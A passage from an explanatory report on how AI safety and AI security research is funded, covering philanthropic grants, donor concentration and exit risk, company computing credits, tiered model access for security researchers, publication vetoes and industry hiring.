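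Its giving then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving expected the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. One $10 million grant, approved 12 days after their first conversation, will help the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The plan closely resembles the 2018 proposal, because a respected outsider would use his standing to recruit his own colleagues.

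The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research institute originally called Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the institute needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The total is more than twenty times what the Future of Life Institute awarded to all 37 of its teams.

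Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The other founders come from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several theories of alignment at once. None of them is very likely to succeed on its own, but the founders hope that partial success in one will fill gaps in another.

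Resolution plans to automate much of the work. AI models would do informal mathematics and run experiments, while experienced researchers chose the questions and judged which results mattered. Each line of research would have to pass both mathematical and experimental tests. For example, in a method called debate, AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge the answer more reliably. A proof might show that honesty is the best strategy for both systems, but the method would still be useless if ordinary training never led them to that strategy. Researchers could use an experiment to check whether it does. Models from different developers would also check each other's work.

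The founders accept that AI models still lack the research judgement of the best people. They also warn that some mistakes will be very hard to catch, and they are not confident that automation will work in time.

If automation lets one good researcher direct the work of many AI agents, it will matter less to funders to recruit many people and more to recruit a few with excellent judgement. That strengthens the case for requiring a track record. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere.

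Resolution's founders already worked on alignment before joining it. If most later recruits also come from alignment groups, the grant will mainly expand the work of existing specialists. The founders' move also took people from the team behind the Alignment Project, which had offered outsiders one of their best routes into the field. Losing them may have made it harder for UK AISI to run the second round it had promised for summer 2026, though a government programme can stall for many reasons.

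### Projects, people, institutes and policy

In 2019, Myers could not find a grant whose only purpose was to let a researcher change direction, but such grants now exist for individuals in AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online grant-making platform Manifund, reports that the training organisation BlueDot Impact offers Career Transition Grants of up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient Giving handed its own career-change programme to BlueDot in September 2026.

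Conventional fellowships are usually tied to a particular location or career stage. Schmidt Sciences, for example, offered up to three residential fellowships for 2027 at $160,000 each, with trustworthy AI among the preferred subjects.

Most of these schemes favour technical work. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, two European grant-makers, aimed a call for proposals at policy specialists instead. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) covered how countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada could make AI safer although the United States and China dominate its development. For instance, they might evaluate AI systems independently or check that both powers were keeping an agreement. The two funders expected to spend about $10 million and welcomed researchers, writers and people who organise meetings. Anyone with a project in mind could complete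 the first application in under an hour.

| Instrument | Example | Usual size | First step | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | 300 words | Two weeks for a first reply, then about two months from the full proposal |
| Career grant | BlueDot's Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45-minute form | 12 days on average |
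| New institute | Resolution | $108 million to $160 million | Conversation with the funder | Six weeks |
| Policy call | Middle powers | $100,000 to $2 million | Form taking under an hour | Up to eight weeks |

All four promise or report decisions in less than five months, which an American philanthropist told the Paris Peace Forum was the best case. Short application forms also suit outsiders, who are the least sure that applying is worth the effort.

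An easy application form shifts much of the work to the funder. When grantmaking.ai, a project of Manifund's, offered $1 million in small grants in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33. Reviewers screened out 143 as unsuitable. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, so a flood of speculative applications would strain it. Some funders avoid the problem by not accepting open applications. FAR.AI had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers but, according to its page *Grantmaking*, considered only those nominated by experts with a strong track record.

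The cryptographer could keep her university post if she won a project grant, and return to her old subject if the work went badly. A career grant is riskier for her because she has to leave her job without knowing whether she will find another, so it suits a recent graduate better. An institute can offer her a salary and experienced colleagues, which are career rewards in the decision model, but it is unlikely to hire her until she has shown she can do the work. These kinds of support are therefore most useful in sequence, starting with a small grant to test her interest and ending with a job. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth a total of $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,200, so most of them could pay for such a test but not for a year's living costs.

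### How few donors there are

Critics of philanthropic funding worry that a few rich people will decide which questions the field studies. Manifund's estimates for 13 funders total about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the total in 2025 and is expected to provide about 54% in 2026.

The effective number of funders measures concentration using every funder's share of the total. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four funders with a quarter each have an effective number of 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4, while a field where one funder provides nearly everything has an effective number just above 1. On Manifund's figures, AI safety had slightly under two effective funders in 2025 and will have about three in 2026.

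These are rough estimates. Some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another, and part of Coefficient Giving's total goes to work other than AI safety. A few smaller funders have no figure for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 column, but by November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's expected share would be 62%. The list leaves out most public and company funding and doesn't separate security from safety.

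The field looks slightly more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by funder, because Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, recommended in its main 2026 round.

A database of individual grants would normally give a better measure, but the one Manifund runs, Trace, relies on public records with large gaps. Coefficient Giving's own list omits the $160 million for Resolution, and its main AI fund had listed only $240.6 million of grants for 2026 by November, much less than the organisation says it committed in August alone. A total based on these records would understate the leading funder's giving. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of Trace's subject labels and that its totals for funders that don't report are best guesses.

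Concentrated funding affects which questions get money. Open Philanthropy said that its 21 areas in 2025 were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and not necessarily the most important. It set a higher bar for three of them, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. When one funder has over half of the money, its staff's preferences shape what the whole field studies, and applicants with unusual ideas have fewer alternatives than they would among several equal funders.

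Open calls let applicants propose ideas that staff had not thought of, but some funders rely on them less than they did. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that after closing its AI governance call in January 2026, the organisation moved staff towards finding and filling gaps themselves. Astralis doesn't usually accept unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety funding. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the proposal for Manifund's small-grants project, argues that large funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks, categories that leave out a cryptographer who has never worked on AI.

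There are good replies to the objection. Few of the 2026 conference papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, which suggests that most researchers who write safety papers don't depend on these donors. Donors also have less power over a professor with a permanent salary than over a small policy group that would close without them. Without Tuna and Moskovitz, the field's questions might have had no funder, so the realistic alternative to one large donor in 2017 may have been less research rather than more varied research.

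The number of donors is also growing. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, has committed $500 million in grants, according to the Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). It is concerned with AI's effects on ordinary people, so it will probably favour different questions. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to a fund that chooses people and lets them choose the project. Coefficient Giving adopted its new name to reflect a "growing multidonor orientation", according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

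More donors will help only if they judge proposals independently. The advisers and evaluators in this field often know one another, and several funds draw on the same people. If separate funders all consult the same five experts, an applicant rejected by one would gain little by applying to the others. Coefficient Giving could do more for variety by letting reviewers from other disciplines, such as cryptography or criminal law, spend part of its budget, even on work that its own staff would have turned down.

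### When a donor leaves

The other objection is that grantees depend on donors who may disappear. The clearest example is the Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and their colleagues launched in February 2022. By August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and the fund closed. Some grantees never received money they had counted on, and many who had received payments in the previous three months had to return them.

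Someone who had left a job for a Future Fund grant could therefore lose the remaining payments and have to return some of the money already paid. The decision model treats a grant as certain once it is won, which was a mistake in this case. The collapse also made later offers less attractive, because a cautious researcher would now ask where the donor's fortune came from.

Total funding for the field recovered. In a discussion of *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of grants connected with effective altruism, one commenter attributed the fall in giving after 2022 to global health and found that funding for other subjects had held steady or grown. However, larger grants from other donors did not necessarily reach the people FTX had funded, so total funding could recover even if many of those people left the field.

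Donors can also withdraw funding from a single grantee. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the unpaid part of a grant it had recommended for a researcher, because it objected to his public statements. The decision may have been right, but it shows that grantees can't count on a recommended grant until it has been paid.

Hewlett's exit from cyber policy was much gentler than the FTX collapse, with years of notice and help with fundraising, but the evaluators still doubted that every think tank would survive. Notice gives an organisation time to look for new donors but doesn't increase the number of donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small AI safety grants, went further when it closed in August 2026 by passing its pending applications and most of its remaining money to another funding round, Lightcone Commons.

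A grantee can reduce its risk of losing all its funding by having several donors. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. An organisation with one donor then has a 10% chance of losing all its income. With four equal donors who decide independently, it has a 34% chance of losing at least a quarter of its income, but only a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all of it. Most organisations can survive small losses. FAR.AI's $30 million of commitments in 2025 came from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

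Resolution has taken the risk of starting with a single funder, Coefficient Giving, and hopes to attract others once it has shown results. Hewlett's experience suggests that this could be difficult, because a very large first grant may convince other donors that they aren't needed. But a founder who had to persuade four donors before hiring anyone would have taken much longer than six weeks to start, and the best candidates might have accepted other jobs. A sole funder could reduce the risk by promising a final year of support if it decides to leave.

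The protection of having several donors also depends on those donors being independent. Resolution expects a large increase in philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who will become rich when Anthropic goes public. Those fortunes all depend on the value of AI companies. If that value fell sharply, several donors could cut their grants in the same year, and an organisation with four such donors might be little safer than one that relied on FTX.

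## Company funding, computing credits and model access

AI companies also support outside research directly. They can supply what foundations and governments usually can't: their own models, large amounts of computing, and permission to run tests they would otherwise block. According to the Paris Peace Forum, industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one. A researcher who studies the strongest systems is therefore nearly always studying a company's product.

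For security researchers, permission to use a model for hacking tasks can matter more than computing power. OpenAI's public models block most requests about hacking, but OpenAI loosens these filters for security professionals it has approved through its Daybreak programme. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's test on advanced security tasks, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version for Daybreak's upper tier, completed 95%. The lower tier, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, completed only 2%, so approval alone isn't enough for these advanced tasks. Even GPT-5.6-Cyber blocks some requests, such as those to find weaknesses in live systems.

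### What a grant can't buy

Suppose the cryptographer wins $200,000 to spend a year measuring how well AI agents can break into test networks. The figures below are illustrative.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | $130,000 |
| University overheads | $20,000 |
| Left for computing | $50,000 |
| Computing needed (100 tasks, 10 attempts at each, 3 models, $50 an attempt) | $150,000 |
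| Shortfall | $100,000 |

The researcher needs repeated attempts because an agent may fail at a task nine times and then succeed. Spending $50 an attempt is not excessive, since the systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge cost about $152 per task. With $50,000 she could test one model fully, or all three with about three attempts at each task. Testing all three would probably lead her to understate what a patient attacker could do.

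Credits worth $100,000 would close the gap, and would probably cost the company less because it values them at the prices it charges. But if refusal rates matched those in OpenAI's test, only about 15 of her 1,000 attempts would get past the refusals with the public version of a model, compared with about 950 with the less restricted version. A foundation could pay for all 1,000 attempts, but only the company can decide which version she uses.

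A researcher who uses models with published weights doesn't risk losing access to them, since nobody can take back a copy she has downloaded. Her results might not hold for the strongest closed models, though.

### Credits and shared funds

In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes the weights of some of its models, began offering up to $50,000 in credits for safety research. Researchers can spend them on Tinker, the company's service for training such models further. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several AI security questions, including whether extra training can make a model much better at defending computer systems without making it much better at attacking them, and whether safeguards can survive retraining meant to remove them.

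Teams only had to send a one-page summary and their CVs by 25 September. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* promised a review within a week, and up to six months of model access and support for the winners. But credits can't pay a salary, so they suit a machine learning group whose staff already have one. The cryptographer would need another funder to pay for her time.

The company offered more for research on interactivity, meaning how models communicate with people in real time. Those grants were $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, so an interactivity project could hire somebody, which a safety project could not. A cheaper way to reach newcomers may be the $250 in credits per student that Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* offers to university classes. Credits for a class of 40 would cost $10,000, and a teacher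 could set the class an exercise on removing a model's safeguards.

The AI Safety Fund gives cash grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, together with donors including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts its total funding at more than $10 million. The first round of grants, in 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would support research only on model versions that companies had already deployed, so researchers could not use the money to look for problems before a release.

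For its second round, the fund issued open calls in late 2024 and received over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 winners, who shared more than $5 million. Several, such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, already specialised in AI safety. A project at Morgan State University compares how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. A security researcher could take up this kind of question without first becoming an expert in machine learning.

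In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google's charitable arm and the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems) jointly offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents with different owners interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names four priorities, one of which is stress-testing the protocols that agents use to establish identity and make commitments. Cryptographers already do similar work, so moving into this area could be a small change for them.

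Applicants to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* could ask for up to $300,000, or for $300,000 to $1 million, over one to two years. One selection criterion is whether a market failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. This is a rough test of whether the work would happen without the grant, and it is unusual in a call that a company helped to finance. The call excludes research that aims to advocate specific policies or laws, so a lawyer could study how agents make contracts but not campaign for a new contract law. Schmidt Sciences normally pays for one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the next, which is a risk for anyone who leaves another field to take part.

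### OpenAI's grants since 2023

OpenAI tried to recruit newcomers in 2023, when it and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put up $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to universities, non-profits and individuals. Applicants needed no experience in alignment and were to get a reply within four weeks of the deadline. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research.

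OpenAI's grant program accepted fewer than 2% of applicants, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). If the average award was $200,000, the program's $10 million funded 50 winners, which implies more than 2,500 applicants. The core of Oxford's winning proposal came from a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, so the money reached at least one early-career researcher.

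OpenAI invited grantees to a chat group with its researchers and planned to hold office hours for them. In May 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team after both team leaders left. The funding seems to have continued, since the University of Oxford announced its award six months later, but grantees may have lost the people best placed to advise or hire them.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. It is open to people from cybersecurity and the social sciences, and severe misuse is one of its priorities, so it fits the 2018 proposal better than the Fast Grants did. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing and mentoring but can't use the company's internal systems. The fellowship lasts less than five months, which gives newcomers even less time to learn than AI Forge's one-year projects.

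OpenAI's cybersecurity grants have moved towards established experts. The company started them in 2023 with a $1 million fund, which it planned to distribute in increments of $10,000. By March 2025 it had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). In February 2026 it committed a further $10 million, all in credits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) asks for teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, nearly the same wording as the 2018 proposal.

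OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients of the credits. Trail of Bits had already come second in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Credits help such companies expand their existing work, so they probably help protect a good deal of software but recruit few people to AI security.

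Anyone can still apply to OpenAI for a research grant or credits with a proposal of up to 3,000 words. OpenAI warns in its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* that it has received thousands of applications and can't answer everyone.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits a far larger sum, $1 billion, to using AI to help protect essential services rather than to studying AI. This is a hundred times the credits the company promised in February. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the whole amount is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants water utilities, electricity networks, small banks and others to use it up within six months.

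Researchers who want to look for flaws in OpenAI's own systems can try for a bug bounty, a payment for each qualifying flaw they report. OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) puts it at nearly $172,000 after another increase. Researchers earn money only if they find a qualifying flaw, so bounties suit people who already have the skills.

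### When the funder makes the product under test

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) bars researchers from publishing work that uses the company's materials, or refers to the company, without its written approval. For example, if a researcher used the company's credits to show that anybody could strip the safeguards from its newest model for $200, the company could block publication to avoid embarrassment, even though it has asked for research on this question. Researchers must also cover the cost of any legal claim against the company that results from their work, while the company's liability to them is capped at $100.

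A company's veto over publication makes a grant less attractive even if the company never uses it. A one-in-five chance of refusal would cut the credit a researcher can expect from a paper by a fifth. The loss would be greater for critical papers, which companies are most likely to block and which are often the most useful to the public.

Companies also influence which questions researchers study. The three papers that inspired the multi-agent call each came from one of its funders. Most of the experiments Thinking Machines suggests involve retraining models, which is the service it sells through Tinker. OpenAI won't consider offensive-security projects for its cybersecurity grants. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the grants a poor source of funding for research on how much a model would help an attacker.

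A company can also withdraw access partway through a project, which was one of the researchers' complaints to the Paris Peace Forum. The European Commission evidently thinks whole countries could lose access too. In July 2026 it announced a plan for European access to advanced AI that covers what to do if a developer restricts or withdraws a model.

A company may have good reasons to see a paper early, such as fixing a flaw before criminals read about it or removing a trade secret. Companies also keep raising their bug bounties, which suggests they have some interest in learning about their own flaws. Thinking Machines encourages grantees to publish, claims no ownership of their work, and says that even proof that a kind of safeguard can't work would be valuable. Some of this research wouldn't happen without the companies' help.

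These are good arguments for accepting credits and access, but weaker ones for letting a company veto publication. A company that needs time to fix a flaw could instead ask for a delay of, say, 90 days, after which the researcher could publish whatever she liked.

Three safeguards would reduce the conflict of interest. An independent panel could choose the projects, the researcher could have a guaranteed right to publish, and the company could offer a "safe harbour", which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. The programmes differ widely in how fully they adopt these safeguards.

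| Programme | Who chooses projects | Publication | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines credits | The company | Company approval needed for work that uses its materials or refers to it | None in the grant terms |
| AI Safety Fund | An outside institute ran the fund at first; the companies' industry body runs it now | In 2024 the fund promised public results | None in its announcements |
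| Multi-agent call | The funders jointly; Schmidt Sciences runs the process | Researchers normally keep their intellectual property, but each funder may add conditions | None in the call |
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants | The company | Applicants must explain how they will share results | None in the application terms |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services contribute to the Alignment Project, where selection is more independent of them because the UK's AI Security Institute runs it. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for tests of the companies' models, has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered it independently until announcing its own closure in June 2025. The companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over.

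Companies can give grantees publication rights on simple terms. OpenAI asked recipients of its Fast Grants only for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end.

These programmes most clearly lack a safe harbour. OpenAI's approved security users can run more tests than the public, but they must still obey its usage policies, so a researcher who misjudges the limits has no promise of protection. This matters most to newcomers, who are less likely to know the unwritten rules or have a lawyer.

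### Whether company money changes the research

Nobody seems to have compared the findings of company-funded and independent research on AI security. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. Part of the gap could arise because companies pay to test the products they expect to succeed. An AI company that wants to find flaws before its customers do has a different motive, but once its product is on sale, it has the same reason to prefer favourable findings.

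The evidence on how funding affects research topics is less worrying. The Paris Peace Forum cites a 2026 report from the Research on Research Institute, which found that targeted programmes shift the direction of research only gradually, and about as much as untargeted funding does. Companies might still have more influence than this suggests, because researchers who dislike one foundation's questions can look for another foundation, but they can get access to GPT-5.6-Cyber only from OpenAI.

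The AI Safety Fund has named its 11 projects, so in two or three years anybody could check how many had published, and whether the unpublished ones were those most likely to embarrass the four companies. Eleven projects are too few to prove much, but the same check would work for every company programme that published a list of its awards.

### Jobs at AI companies

Companies can also recruit experts by employing them, and a job can make changing fields worthwhile when no ordinary grant would. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Those figures cover AI as a whole, and the share in AI security could be quite different.

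Whether company hiring helps AI security research depends on where the recruits come from. Suppose a company hires ten people to work on AI security, four from other fields and six who already worked on it at universities and charities. The field gains four people, but public-interest research loses six, along with the students they would have taught.

The ten may achieve more inside the company. They can examine a model before its release and get a flaw fixed in days, whereas an outside fellow can't see the internal systems. But they can't always publish what they find, and their employer can stop supporting the work. Miles Brundage, lead author on the 2018 report, later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which the company dissolved when he left in October 2024. OpenAI disbanded another group, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months.

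Industry hiring may even affect researchers who don't work for AI companies. If most new PhDs go into industry, a student who tests a company's model may be testing a future employer's product, and she might soften her conclusions without anyone asking her to.

Universities could lose fewer researchers to companies by holding posts open for people who join one for a year or two. A cryptographer could then work on unreleased models and come back to teach others what she had learned, if her contract allowed it.
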